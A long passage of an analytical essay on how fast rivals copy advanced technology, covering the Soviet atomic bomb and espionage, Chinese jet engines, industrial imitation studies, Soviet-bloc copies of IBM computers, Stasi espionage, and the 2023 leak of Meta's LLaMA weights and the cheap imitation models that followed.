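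Stealth is the Gillis' best example of how little published information can help a rival. A Soviet physicist explained in a journal in 1962 how to reduce radar reflections, and Russia and China both examined an F-117 lost over Serbia in 1999. Yet, as they wrote in The Diplomat in 2019, no other country had fielded a bomber like the American B-2, which entered service in 1989.

China's jet engines fit this theory very well. China had examples, blueprints, money and foreign teachers, but it still had to go through most of the same failures as other engine makers. The K-13 fits too, because a Sidewinder is small and simple and the Soviets already had the right industry. The RQ-170 fits if the Iranian copies are as unstealthy as they seem, which is likely but unproven.

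These cases don't show that copying has become harder over time, because a missile is easier to copy than a jet engine in any decade. Showing a trend requires comparable weapons from different periods. The Gillis chose the *Dreadnought* battleship and the F-22 because each was the most advanced system of its day.

The Gillis say that Germany copied the *Dreadnought* in three to five years, while China had not matched the F-22 after more than twenty, but they count the two periods from different starting points. The German count starts around the time the British ship appeared, while the Chinese count starts with China's own programme in the late 1990s, several years before the F-22 entered service. If both periods run from when the leader's weapon entered service to when the rival's did, Germany took three years (1906 to 1909) and China took twelve (2005 to 2017). Twelve years is still four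 times as long, and the Gillis judge the Chinese fighter inferior, so a weaker form of their conclusion still holds.

Robert Farley raised other objections in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). One is that many of the weapons whose spread worries governments, such as cruise and ballistic missiles, are ones that many industrialised countries can build if they choose to. He also thinks guided munitions are a better modern counterpart to the *Dreadnought* than stealth fighters are because, like the *Dreadnought*, they mostly rearrange existing technology. China has mastered guided munitions better than stealth. The Gillis replied that the F-22 could also be called a new arrangement of improved older parts. That answers the charge that they compared two different kinds of innovation, but not the objection that many countries can build cruise missiles.

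Farley also complained that they had left out export controls and said little about the arms trade. Both matter for the engines. China could field fighters before its own engines were reliable because it could keep buying Russian ones. Legal purchases and joint production may also spread technology better than cyber-espionage, which gets most of the attention.

The Gillis mention another possible reason for the delay. During the Cold War China was poor and isolated, and its leaders gave military aviation less attention than missiles or warships. Starting late with a weak industry probably accounts for some of the decades the WS-10 took, and a richer country with better factories might have needed far fewer. The J-20 suggests that such delays shrink with practice. In 2019 the Gillis quoted three defence experts who rated China's near-term prospects of narrowing the engine gap as poor. Two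 years later the J-20 was flying in public with Chinese engines, but in December 2026 it was still unclear how many J-20s had received the engine China designed for them.

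## The Soviet atomic bomb and the stolen American design

Soviet engineers took about four years to build an atomic bomb from stolen American papers, which included a detailed description of the design. They never had an American bomb to take apart. The United States exploded the first nuclear device on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test in New Mexico. The Soviet Union followed on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, with a plutonium bomb that Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, rates at 22 kilotons (the energy of 22,000 tons of TNT). The lag was 49 months, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

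The copying time is harder to state, because the Soviets were stealing information for years before they got the design.

| Clock starts | Date | Until the Soviet test |
|---|---|---|
| A spy passes on Britain's first bomb study | September 1941 | 7 years 11 months |
| Spies report that reactors can make plutonium for a bomb | March 1943 | 6 years 5 months |
| Klaus Fuchs hands over his description of the bomb | June 1945 | 4 years 2 months |
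| The Trinity test | July 1945 | 4 years 1 month |
| Stalin orders a crash programme | August 1945 | 4 years |

The last three figures are nearly the same only because the events all happened in one summer. Measured from when each programme became a top priority, the Soviet copy took longer than the American original, which took less than three years from September 1942.

### What the spies passed on

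An atomic bomb needs kilograms of a material whose atoms split easily, either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it is extremely laborious. Plutonium has to be made from ordinary uranium in a nuclear reactor, but chemists can then extract it.

Soviet physicists were working on an atomic bomb before any spy reported on one. Shortly before the German invasion of June 1941, Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton calculated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, according to the historian David Holloway in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). That autumn John Cairncross, a private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow the conclusions of Britain's MAUD committee, which thought a bomb feasible within a few years. Lavrentiy Beria suspected a trap,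 and German armies were approaching Moscow, so nobody acted on the report. Stalin did not order a research project until September 1942. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led it, had about 20 scientists in 1943.

One report that reached him that March had little detail but was very valuable. Soviet physicists had calculated in 1940 that a reactor would need enriched uranium (uranium with extra uranium-235), which put reactors out of reach. They had considered only an even mixture of uranium and moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that they split more atoms. Then they learned that the British and Americans were working on reactors with natural uranium. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), they then considered uneven arrangements and almost immediately found the right one, a lattice of uranium lumps inside the moderator. They also learned that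 such a reactor would make plutonium and that plutonium would work in a bomb.

Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, joined the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944 as part of a British mission. He warned the Soviets that atoms in reactor-made plutonium often split spontaneously. This rules out the simplest type of bomb, which fires one piece of material into another like a shell from a gun, because the chain reaction would start too early and the bomb would fizzle. Plutonium needs implosion, in which explosives surrounding a ball of the metal squeeze it from all sides at once. Los Alamos had discovered the problem in the spring of 1944, and the resulting crisis almost led its director, Robert Oppenheimer, to resign. The Soviets had no plutonium to test, so without Fuchs's warning they would have found out much later.

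Fuchs followed the warning with a description of the implosion bomb. Theodore Hall, another physicist at Los Alamos, had already described implosion and the purification of plutonium. The machinist David Greenglass passed on details of the shaped explosive charges. Historians identified a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a commentary on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes a Soviet physicist who joined the secret police's atomic espionage department after the war and found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes.

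### Why the first Soviet bomb was American

Kurchatov couldn't tell most of his colleagues where the information came from. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, explains that he proposed promising lines of research and suggested ideas in seminars, and that the physicists then did the work themselves. Many of them believed that another Soviet group was studying the same problems. Kurchatov became known for his remarkable intuition. Repeating the Americans' work must have taken time, but it also checked papers that Beria had long suspected were disinformation.

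Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, and a few trusted colleagues received Fuchs's documents in the second half of 1945, when they were already working on their own design. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose the American design because they were under pressure to be quick, and MacKenzie adds that they thought it safer. A failed test would have wasted scarce plutonium and might have been fatal to the scientists. A story later went round among them that Beria had a list of who would be shot and who imprisoned if the bomb failed. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but the story shows that the scientists feared punishment.

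Nuclear Weapon Archive calls the Soviet bomb an exact copy of the American design, made at Beria's insistence. The bomb's builders thought it was very close, with minor differences. In 1951 they tested their own design, which was lighter and more powerful.

### Uranium set the pace

Khariton had the essential description of the bomb nearly four years before the test, but he had no plutonium. In August 1945 the Soviet government didn't even know where it would get the uranium to make it, and had not prospected seriously at home. Khariton and another physicist had gone to Germany that spring and found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Kurchatov estimated that this find alone saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, which started up in December 1946. The Americans had removed about 1,000 tons from a part of Germany that was due to become Soviet territory,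 and had bombed a German plant that made uranium metal.

In 1946 the Soviets found large uranium deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains, in their zone of Germany. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people worked on the atomic project in 1951. About half of them mined or prospected for uranium, according to Holloway's breakdown.

Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947, but the reactors caused further delays. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that problems forced the Soviets to close their first plutonium production reactor for a year. The plants for separating uranium-235 were delayed even longer and produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway thinks that if these plants had worked sooner, the first Soviet bomb would have been the simpler gun type, and Fuchs's description of implosion would have mattered much less.

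American spending shows a similar imbalance. By Ord's figures, Los Alamos accounted for only 4% of the cost of the Manhattan Project, while the sites that made uranium-235 and plutonium accounted for about 80%. The counterpart of these scarce materials in AI is compute. Ord warns that the spending shares understate the importance of scientific insight, because in wartime no government could buy many more first-rate physicists. Even so, the spies could steal the results of that insight but not the factories, which the Soviet Union had to pay for itself.

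### How much time did spying save?

According to Carnegie Quarterly, Holloway's best estimate is that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, so spying saved two or three years. He bases this mainly on how advanced Soviet nuclear physics was in 1939–41 and on the later Soviet success with hydrogen bombs. Ord says the usual estimate is one to two years. He cites Rhodes, who says two, chiefly because the Soviets learned about plutonium in March 1943 and would otherwise have had to wait until August 1945.

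Rhodes probably overstates the value of that early warning. Two years' notice is less useful to a laboratory with 20 scientists and almost no uranium than to a crash programme. The American government also published much of the same information in the Smyth Report of 12 August 1945, which described how to make plutonium but left out implosion. Fuchs's warning about spontaneous fission is a better argument that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or more. Without it, Soviet designers might have prepared a gun-type plutonium bomb and discovered the problem only when their own reactors had produced some plutonium. After Los Alamos discovered the same problem, it needed more than a year to make implosion work, even with a much stronger team.

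The people who took part had reasons to overstate or understate how much espionage helped. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, Russian intelligence released some of the stolen papers after the failed coup of August 1991, apparently to repair its reputation. Khariton and Smirnov (1993) replied in *The Khariton version* that secret service veterans were exaggerating their own importance. Khariton maintained that his scientists had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments anyway. That may be true, but an experiment is much less risky when the result is already known.

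The hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion, gives some idea of what Soviet physicists could do without stolen plans. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an American concept called the "classical Super", which the Americans dropped in 1951 for a better idea. Beria's officials gave the concept to Zeldovich's group and kept it from a second group, which included the young physicist Andrei Sakharov. Sakharov came up with a different design, which the Soviets tested successfully in August 1953.

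### The American forecasts

At the end of the war, most American atomic scientists thought the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build a bomb, which was almost exactly right. Many officers and politicians expected it to take much longer. The New York Review of Books, reviewing Holloway, connects this with a widespread view that the Soviets were scientifically backward. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, also thought uranium was rare. In December 1945 he claimed the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium supplies. He was right that uranium would be the Soviets' greatest difficulty, but he mistakenly treated the known deposits as the world's total, when hardly anyone had yet had a reason to look for more.

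American intelligence estimates did not improve with four more years of evidence. In July 1949 the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one a few weeks later, which astonished Washington even though the test was two years behind Kurchatov's original schedule.

### Britain had the people and took longer

If lack of experience slowed the Soviets, Britain should have been much faster. More than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles. A 1946 American law ended the collaboration, and the next year Britain started its own project to copy the same plutonium bomb. The veterans wrote a working manual from memory. Fuchs was especially helpful because he had an outstanding memory and had taken papers with him for the Soviets.

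Britain tested its bomb in October 1952, after about five years of work. The veterans could list the components, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't corrode. The explosive charges shrank unevenly in their moulds, and the team filled the gaps with PVC tape. The Americans had assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground, but the British thought it unsafe to take off with a complete weapon and planned to insert the core during flight. They then worried that this might start a chain reaction by accident, so they redesigned the centre of the bomb in 1950 and changed it again in 1951.

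Planners in 1944 had expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people. By 1952 the programme had over 5,000 non-industrial staff, more than 1,000 of them working on weapons. It also had less money for producing plutonium than it needed, and other government departments were reluctant to release skilled people. Stalin's programme did not have these problems. The comparison suggests that priority and fissile material mattered more than having people who had done the work before, although a single case can't separate the effects of these factors.

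### Tacit knowledge and its critics

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, and that each new country therefore partly reinvents the bomb even when it has the plans. Part of their evidence is that Los Alamos badly misjudged its task. In 1942 Oppenheimer thought three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Most of the trouble turned out to be practical, such as casting high explosive without cracks or bubbles.

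They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but still regarded a prediction within 25% of a bomb's actual yield as pretty good. They said a new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One had tried to write a secret textbook of everything he knew and found that he couldn't.

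The third part is the record of other countries. MacKenzie and Spinardi date the programmes as follows, counting from the start of development.

| Country | Start | First test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 |

Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese design and still took several years to master implosion. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies, but by 1991 it had neither enough enriched uranium nor a finished design, and inspectors blamed a lack of skilled people. (An Israeli air raid had also destroyed the reactor that might have supplied its plutonium.)

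The two sociologists admit that the historical evidence is weak because nearly every country had to make its own fissile material, so the years in the table don't show how long the design took. The exception is Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, which could use the national stock of material and read Los Alamos's reports. Its first two bombs fizzled in 1953, and the first was so weak that it left its own tower standing. But Livermore was deliberately trying a new kind of core, so these failures provide little evidence about whether copying a bomb requires tacit knowledge.

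They also concede that the first tests by all the later nuclear powers seem to have succeeded, which weakens any strong version of their argument. Many of the designers they interviewed were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them an interest in stressing judgement and experience, though colleagues who favoured the ban agreed with them about tacit knowledge. The designers were also experts in highly refined weapons. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, once argued that someone with enough fissile material could make a crude bomb with kitchen mixing bowls and plastic explosive. He later argued more cautiously, in a joint analysis, that even a crude bomb would need people with experience of several specialised techniques. The three novices of the Nth Country Experiment produced a credible design, but they never had to cast or machine anything.

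MacKenzie and Spinardi show convincingly that a rival who has the plans still has much work to do, but they are less convincing on how this affected the date of the first Soviet test. Much of the work on explosives and detonators could go on while the reactors were still being prepared, so a slow design team need not have delayed the test. Tacit knowledge would matter more to a country that could buy plutonium, because it would not have to wait for reactors.

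### Withheld results and suspicious silences

The Americans also tried to keep rivals from getting information. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, began asking colleagues to stop publishing. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, and on 22 April it published measurements showing that a chain reaction was possible. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission and set up a project in the war office.

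Szilard had more success in 1940, when he persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold his finding that graphite was a good moderator. German scientists measured graphite themselves and wrongly concluded that it was a poor moderator, perhaps because their samples were impure. According to Ord, they never discovered the mistake. British scientists had made the same mistake, but the Americans told them about it. The Germans relied instead on heavy water, which came mainly from a single plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

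This is probably the best example of scientific secrecy slowing a rival, but the effect of secrecy is hard to isolate. Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in the American journal *Physical Review* that same year, and the Germans apparently missed it. A paper by Fermi, who had already won a Nobel Prize, would have been harder to overlook. The German programme also never got major political support, and it didn't try the lattice arrangement until February 1945. Graphite might have given Germany a working reactor, but a bomb during the war would still have been very unlikely.

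Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through recent American journals and found that articles on fission had disappeared. According to a review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, Flerov concluded that the work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project. Ord dates the Soviet realisation to 1940, two years before Flerov's letter, when the best-known names began to vanish from the journals. It's unclear how much difference the letter made, since Moscow already had the MAUD findings and Holloway links Stalin's order in September 1942 to a separate report about German work.

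The first edition of the Smyth Report also included a sentence on reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. American officials noticed the sentence and cut it from the second edition. Within a few months, Soviet readers had compared the two editions sentence by sentence, and the deletion alerted them to the problem.

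## How fast companies copy one another's products

Famous weapons are a poor guide to how long copying usually takes, because historians tend to write about projects that were difficult or changed the balance of power. Economists have asked companies about more ordinary products and found that information leaks quickly. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. The details of the product or process, including how it worked, generally leaked within about a year.

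These figures only measure how soon rivals find out. They still have to build the thing, which usually takes much longer.

### How much time imitators save

In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield summarises a 1981 study of the building stage that he did with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner. They collected data on 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. For each product, they compared the innovator's costs and time with those of a legal imitator, from the start of each firm's research until its product was on sale. On average, the imitator spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long.

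The products varied very widely around these averages. For about half of them, the imitator took either less than 40% as long as the innovator or longer than the innovator. For about one in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original work, and not because the imitator made a better product. The innovator often had know-how, gained from years of making similar products, that its patents didn't disclose. Britain's bomb-makers lacked this kind of tacit knowledge when they tried to cast plutonium.

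The study partly avoids the problem of forgotten failures because it includes 14 products that nobody had imitated yet. But for those, the researchers had to rely on estimates from the innovating firms, which may like to think their products are hard to copy.

This study measures imitation time from the start of the imitator's own research, much as the B-29 count starts with Stalin's order to copy the plane. Imitation time can therefore differ greatly from the lag between the two products reaching the market. In an invented example, a firm begins research in January 2000, decides a year later to develop a product, and puts it on sale in January 2005. A rival hears of the decision after 15 months, in April 2002, and starts work at once. If it needs 70% of the innovator's five years, or three and a half years, its version goes on sale in October 2005, only nine months after the original.

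Rivals often prefer to see whether a product sells before copying it. Among the successful patented products in the sample, 60% had a direct imitator within four years of going on sale.

### Patents, secrecy and head starts

Patents often did little to delay imitators. The firms in the 1981 study estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11%. They thought patents had delayed the first imitator by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15%. Drugs were the main exception. A chemist can often work out quickly what a new drug contains, so without a patent there may be little to stop a rival from making it.

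In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) had 650 research managers in 130 industries rate how well different methods protect an innovation. For new manufacturing processes, the managers generally rated patents last, behind secrecy, a head start and the experience a firm gains by producing first. For new products, they rated a head start, production experience, and good sales and service well above patents.

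Secrecy worked better for processes than for products. A company can keep a process inside its factory, but it wants customers to hear about its product's advantages and buy it, and rivals can buy it too. Turbine blades are an extreme case of this difference.

The managers also thought that few firms were capable of copying a given innovation, typically three to five for a major one and six to ten for an ordinary one. Average imitation times therefore describe only these capable rivals, and a country or company outside that group may take far longer or never succeed. In some industries, including guided missiles, copying was very expensive even though patents gave little protection. Levin and colleagues attributed this to the products' complexity, which fits the Gillis' explanation for China's trouble with jet engines.

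A head start could be valuable even where copying was quick. Levin and colleagues found almost no connection between how highly managers in an industry rated a head start and how long they thought duplication took. An innovator may need only a few months to win customers and lower its production costs, and a rival that then launches an equal product still has to catch up on both.

These ratings are opinions, and managers in the same industry often disagreed. The sample also left out companies that weren't publicly traded, so it probably missed many start-ups. But the rating for patents stayed low when the researchers weighted and grouped the answers in different ways.

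### How the information gets out

Companies learn about rivals' technology by taking products apart, reading patents and papers, hiring people and talking to suppliers. Managers in Levin's survey rated their own independent research as the most effective way to learn about it. Independent research helps because a team already working on a problem can make sense of a hint that would mean nothing to an outsider. Soviet physicists did this when they heard that natural uranium would work in a reactor.

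Companies that hire a rival's engineers gain know-how they can't get by taking its product apart, and AI laboratories also hire from one another. In the survey, industries that found hiring useful as a source also tended to find publications, technical meetings and informal conversations useful.

Companies sometimes share know-how with their rivals willingly. Eric von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, interviewed managers at 11 American steel minimills, small plants that melt scrap in electric furnaces. All but one of the firms routinely traded technical know-how with other producers, sometimes including direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would telephone someone he had met at a conference. The other engineer would help if the answer wasn't vital to his own firm, and would expect a favour in return. Some firms even trained competitors' workers free of charge or sent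 their own staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

The firms chose partners who had something to offer. A manager at Chaparral, one of the largest producers, said the company let rivals into its plant only if they opened theirs in return. Quanex was the exception, and von Hippel chose to study it because other firms had told him it was unusual. It allowed no plant visits and said it had nothing to learn from rivals, some of whom disagreed.

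Firms that wanted to keep a secret could sometimes do so for years. One minimill found a way to roll a shape that no other minimill could make, and earned an extra $140 a ton from it at a time when wire rod, a common product, cost about $284 a ton to make. The firm lost its advantage when its production staff infuriated the sales department by explaining the method to a competitor at a trade meeting.

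Even a firm with disciplined engineers has to let outsiders into its plant. According to von Hippel, equipment suppliers visit to sell, repair and advise, and they are quick to notice modifications and tell other customers. Buyers also ask for tours to check quality. He could not verify what firms told him about trading know-how, but they independently described very similar habits. His early interviews suggested that such trading was common in aerospace and rare among makers of powdered-metal parts.

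Citation studies give longer times than Mansfield's leak figures. In *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (2006), the economists Adams, Clemmons and Stephan traced citations between American firms and found a typical lag of 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for patented technology. Each lag ends when another firm's paper or patent cites the earlier one, so it includes the time the second firm took to learn about the idea, do new work with it and publish the result. Its engineers may have known about the idea for years before then, and a firm that copies a product without publishing anything never appears in the data. The figures therefore don't measure copying time, and they don't contradict Mansfield's.

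### The Soviet bloc copies IBM

Most of the copying in these studies involved one company and one product, but the Soviet Union and its allies tried to copy a whole family of computers, IBM's System/360. First produced in 1964–65, the System/360 came in several sizes that could run the same programs, so a customer could move to a larger machine without replacing its software. The Soviet bloc's version was the Unified System, usually known as Ryad. *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers*, a detailed study published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 1978, describes the family as "effectively a reverse engineering" of IBM's.

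It is uncertain when the Soviet Union decided to copy IBM's computers. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, wrote that a senior Soviet official had revealed the decision about ten years earlier. The official history dated the decision to December 1969, when six governments signed a cooperation agreement. But in February 1967, according to the Russian history site computer-museum.ru, a ministry issued a directive choosing a design bureau to lead the project. The first prototypes were tested in 1971, and production began in 1972.

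| Clock starts | Until Ryad production begins (1972) |
|---|---|
| IBM starts producing the System/360, 1964–65 | 7 to 8 years |
| A Soviet official reveals the decision to copy it, about 1964 | About 8 years |
| The ministry chooses a lead design bureau, February 1967 | About 5 years |
| Six governments sign the agreement, December 1969 | 2 to 3 years |

The short figure at the bottom is misleading. According to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), the Soviet Union and East Germany had already tried to use IBM's architecture in earlier computers, but their electronic components weren't good enough. Several local teams had probably been adapting IBM's designs before the governments agreed to cooperate.

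The Soviet bloc chose to copy IBM's System/360 partly because it had succeeded and partly because so much software and design information was available for it. The CIA thought IBM's technical documents, public and confidential, had helped more than taking apart IBM computers. Soviet components differed from IBM's, so engineers could not simply reproduce the circuits. They copied the architecture (the instructions and data formats that programs rely on) and designed much of the rest themselves.

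The results were uneven. Hungarian users failed to run an IBM program on the small ES-1020, but East Germany's ES-1040 ran IBM's own operating system without modification. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, a memo from before large-scale production began, described the whole programme as at least three years behind schedule.

Critics have argued that copying IBM kept the Soviet bloc a generation behind. By the time Ryad production started, IBM had introduced the System/370. The bloc completed its first prototypes with System/370 features in 1976 and began producing them in the late 1970s. Once its users had programs written for IBM's architecture, the bloc also had a strong reason to keep following IBM. The CIA estimated that Soviet-bloc computers were about seven years behind in the mid-1970s and expected the lag to grow. It predicted that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using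 computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, which implies a lag of around 15 years.

Copying IBM can explain a steady lag but not one that doubles, because a copier that needs seven years for each generation should stay about seven years behind. The CIA's report blames the growing lag on poor administration, unreliable supplies and a weak microelectronics industry, which would have held back a Soviet design too. Some Soviet computer scientists had wanted to develop their own BESM or Minsk machines instead of copying IBM, but by 1967 the country's leaders had concluded that earlier efforts to speed up domestic computing had failed and that the gap was still growing. Copying probably didn't cause most of the delay, though it likely ruled out overtaking IBM.

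### What East Germany's spies achieved

East Germany's success with the ES-1040 computer was partly due to espionage. By 1970 its experts had acquired and reverse-engineered more than a dozen computers, including the IBM 360. The Stasi, the East German security ministry, had informants throughout West German industry, and its database of what they sent survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses this database to measure what East Germany as a whole gained from stealing technology.

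Glitz and Meyersson (2017), an earlier version of the same study, describes the database, which lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from nearly 3,000 informants. Each entry has a date, a source and keywords, and the economists used the keywords to assign entries to 16 industries. About two-thirds of the entries they could assign concerned computers and electronics.

They then compared this flow of information with *total factor productivity*, a measure of how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They tested whether a larger inflow to an industry over three years led to a narrower productivity gap with West Germany over the next three. They allowed for lasting differences between industries, events that affected all industries, the size of the existing gap and each country's patent applications. The effect was smaller when they used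 one-year periods, which is consistent with factories needing more than a year to use stolen information.

The main difficulty is that the Stasi may have sent its spies to industries that were about to catch up anyway. To address this, Glitz and Meyersson looked at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps often because they had retired or changed jobs. This approach gave a larger estimate of the benefit of espionage. They also repeated the comparison for 18 other developed countries that had received none of the information, and none showed a significant narrowing of the gap with West Germany.

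The published study estimates that without industrial espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The 2017 version put the reduction at about 6%, so the estimate depends heavily on the method. Either way, the effect was modest compared with the productivity gap. By the 2017 estimates, West German industry was about 2.9 times as productive as East German industry in 1989. In electronics it was about 5.2 times as productive, and would have been 6.6 times as productive without the spying. The gap in electronics still grew between 1972 and 1989, even though the Stasi spied on that industry most.

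A small number of very good items brought most of the benefit. Only 2.8% of the information that the Stasi graded received a rating of "very valuable". Espionage also helped most in industries where East Germany was already fairly close to West Germany technologically, presumably because East German engineers could understand and use what they received. The Soviet Union's advantage over China in copying the Sidewinder fits this pattern.

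Spying looks extremely cheap for what it achieved. The foreign intelligence service's annual operating budget in the late 1980s was about 17.5 million East German marks plus 13.5 million West German marks, while the economists estimate the benefits in 1988 at around 7.3 billion West German marks. However, the budget excludes what factories spent to use the information, and the benefit estimate comes from a model.

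Espionage also reduced East Germany's own research. In the 2017 version, industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. A one-standard-deviation increase in the flow of information was associated with a fall in patent applications equal to about half the average East German rate. Some of this fall may reflect engineers working on copied technology, which they could not patent as new, rather than doing less work. But the Stasi claimed that its espionage had saved the country about 75 million marks in research spending, so replacing some research was part of the purpose. Meyersson, quoted by the news site OODA Loop, called espionage "a way to keep up" and said it was not a strategy for becoming a world leader.

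The historian Kristie Macrakis takes a harsher view. She considers the Stasi's technical espionage ultimately a failure because its secrecy clashed with the openness that good research needs. For example, the East German company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip on 27 November 1986. The deliveries she lists arrived at least 18 months later, between May and September 1988.

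## The leak of Meta's LLaMA weights and later leaks of AI code and weights

In 2023, Meta released its LLaMA language models to a few approved researchers, and a leak made them available to anyone with a decent internet connection within a week, much less time than the Stasi needed to deliver a memory chip.

Meta announced the LLaMA models on 24 February. The four versions had between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. Meta's researchers reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, a far larger OpenAI model from 2020, on most tests. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March, a download link appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link was for a torrent, in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others,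 so Meta had no single server to shut down. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's own page for the project.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Time since the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Meta announces LLaMA | 7 days before |
| 3 March | The weights appear on 4chan | 0 |
| 4 March | A user reports running the smallest version | 1 day |
| 10 March | A programmer gets it working on a laptop | 7 days |
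| 13 March | Stanford announces Alpaca, a version that follows instructions | 10 days |
| 30 March | A Berkeley-led group announces Vicuna, a chatbot | 27 days |
| 18 July | Meta releases Llama 2 for almost anyone to download | 4½ months |

The user who ran the model on 4 March, quoted in gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023), needed about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, which only the most expensive gaming cards had. Six days later the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran the same model on a MacBook. Llama.cpp rounds each weight from 16 bits to 4, which is called quantisation. This shrinks the 7-billion-parameter version from about 13 gigabytes to about 4 but makes it slightly worse. Within days hobbyists had it working on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, at roughly ten seconds a token.

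### Alpaca and Vicuna

Meta had only pre-trained LLaMA, so it could continue a text but was bad at following instructions. To fix this, a Stanford team started with 175 example tasks written by people. It used an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to generate 52,000 more in the same style, with answers, which cost less than $500. Training the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on these examples took three hours on eight data-centre chips and cost less than $100. Team members then compared the resulting model, Alpaca, with text-davinci-003 in a blind test. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

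The Vicuna group spent about $300 training the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly. It then used GPT-4 to grade ChatGPT's and the new model's answers to 80 questions. The new model, Vicuna, got about 90% of ChatGPT's score, though the group called this test non-scientific.

Imitating ChatGPT for a few hundred dollars did not necessarily produce a model as capable. Another Berkeley group tested imitations of this kind that May and found that human raters liked their answers, but that the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. On tasks that the imitation data didn't cover well, they had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. The prices also exclude the cost of developing LLaMA, which Meta had paid.

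Stanford and Berkeley probably didn't need the copy leaked on 4chan, because university teams could ask Meta for the weights. Stanford held back Alpaca's weights while it talked to Meta, according to the newsletter article *Runaway LLaMA*. The Vicuna group released only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, which are useless without the original. The leak let anyone with the torrent add Vicuna's differences to LLaMA's weights or train their own version of Alpaca. Within days of Stanford's announcement, the developer Eric Wang had published code for training an Alpaca-style model in a few hours on one gaming card.

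### Running a model and building one

People who downloaded LLaMA's weights could not use them to recreate Llama 2. Meta's researchers had trained the largest LLaMA model on 1.4 trillion tokens, using 2,048 data-centre chips for about 21 days. They estimated that developing the whole family of models took the same number of chips about five months. The weights file contained neither the training text nor any record of what had gone wrong during those months.

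In a project called OpenLLaMA, two Berkeley researchers rebuilt Meta's smaller models from scratch, using Meta's published paper and an open imitation of its training data that other developers had released in April 2023. In June, less than four months after the paper came out, they published 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions that scored about as well as Meta's. The leaked weights contributed little or nothing, because training from scratch starts with random numbers. The larger version was a fifth of the size of the largest LLaMA.

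After the leak, a Meta spokesperson said that some people had tried to get round the approval process, but defended the release policy as a balance between responsibility and openness. The company asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove material that helped people get the weights, but this did not affect the torrent. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg asking how Meta had assessed the risks. Six weeks later Meta changed course and released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed commercial use by everyone except companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

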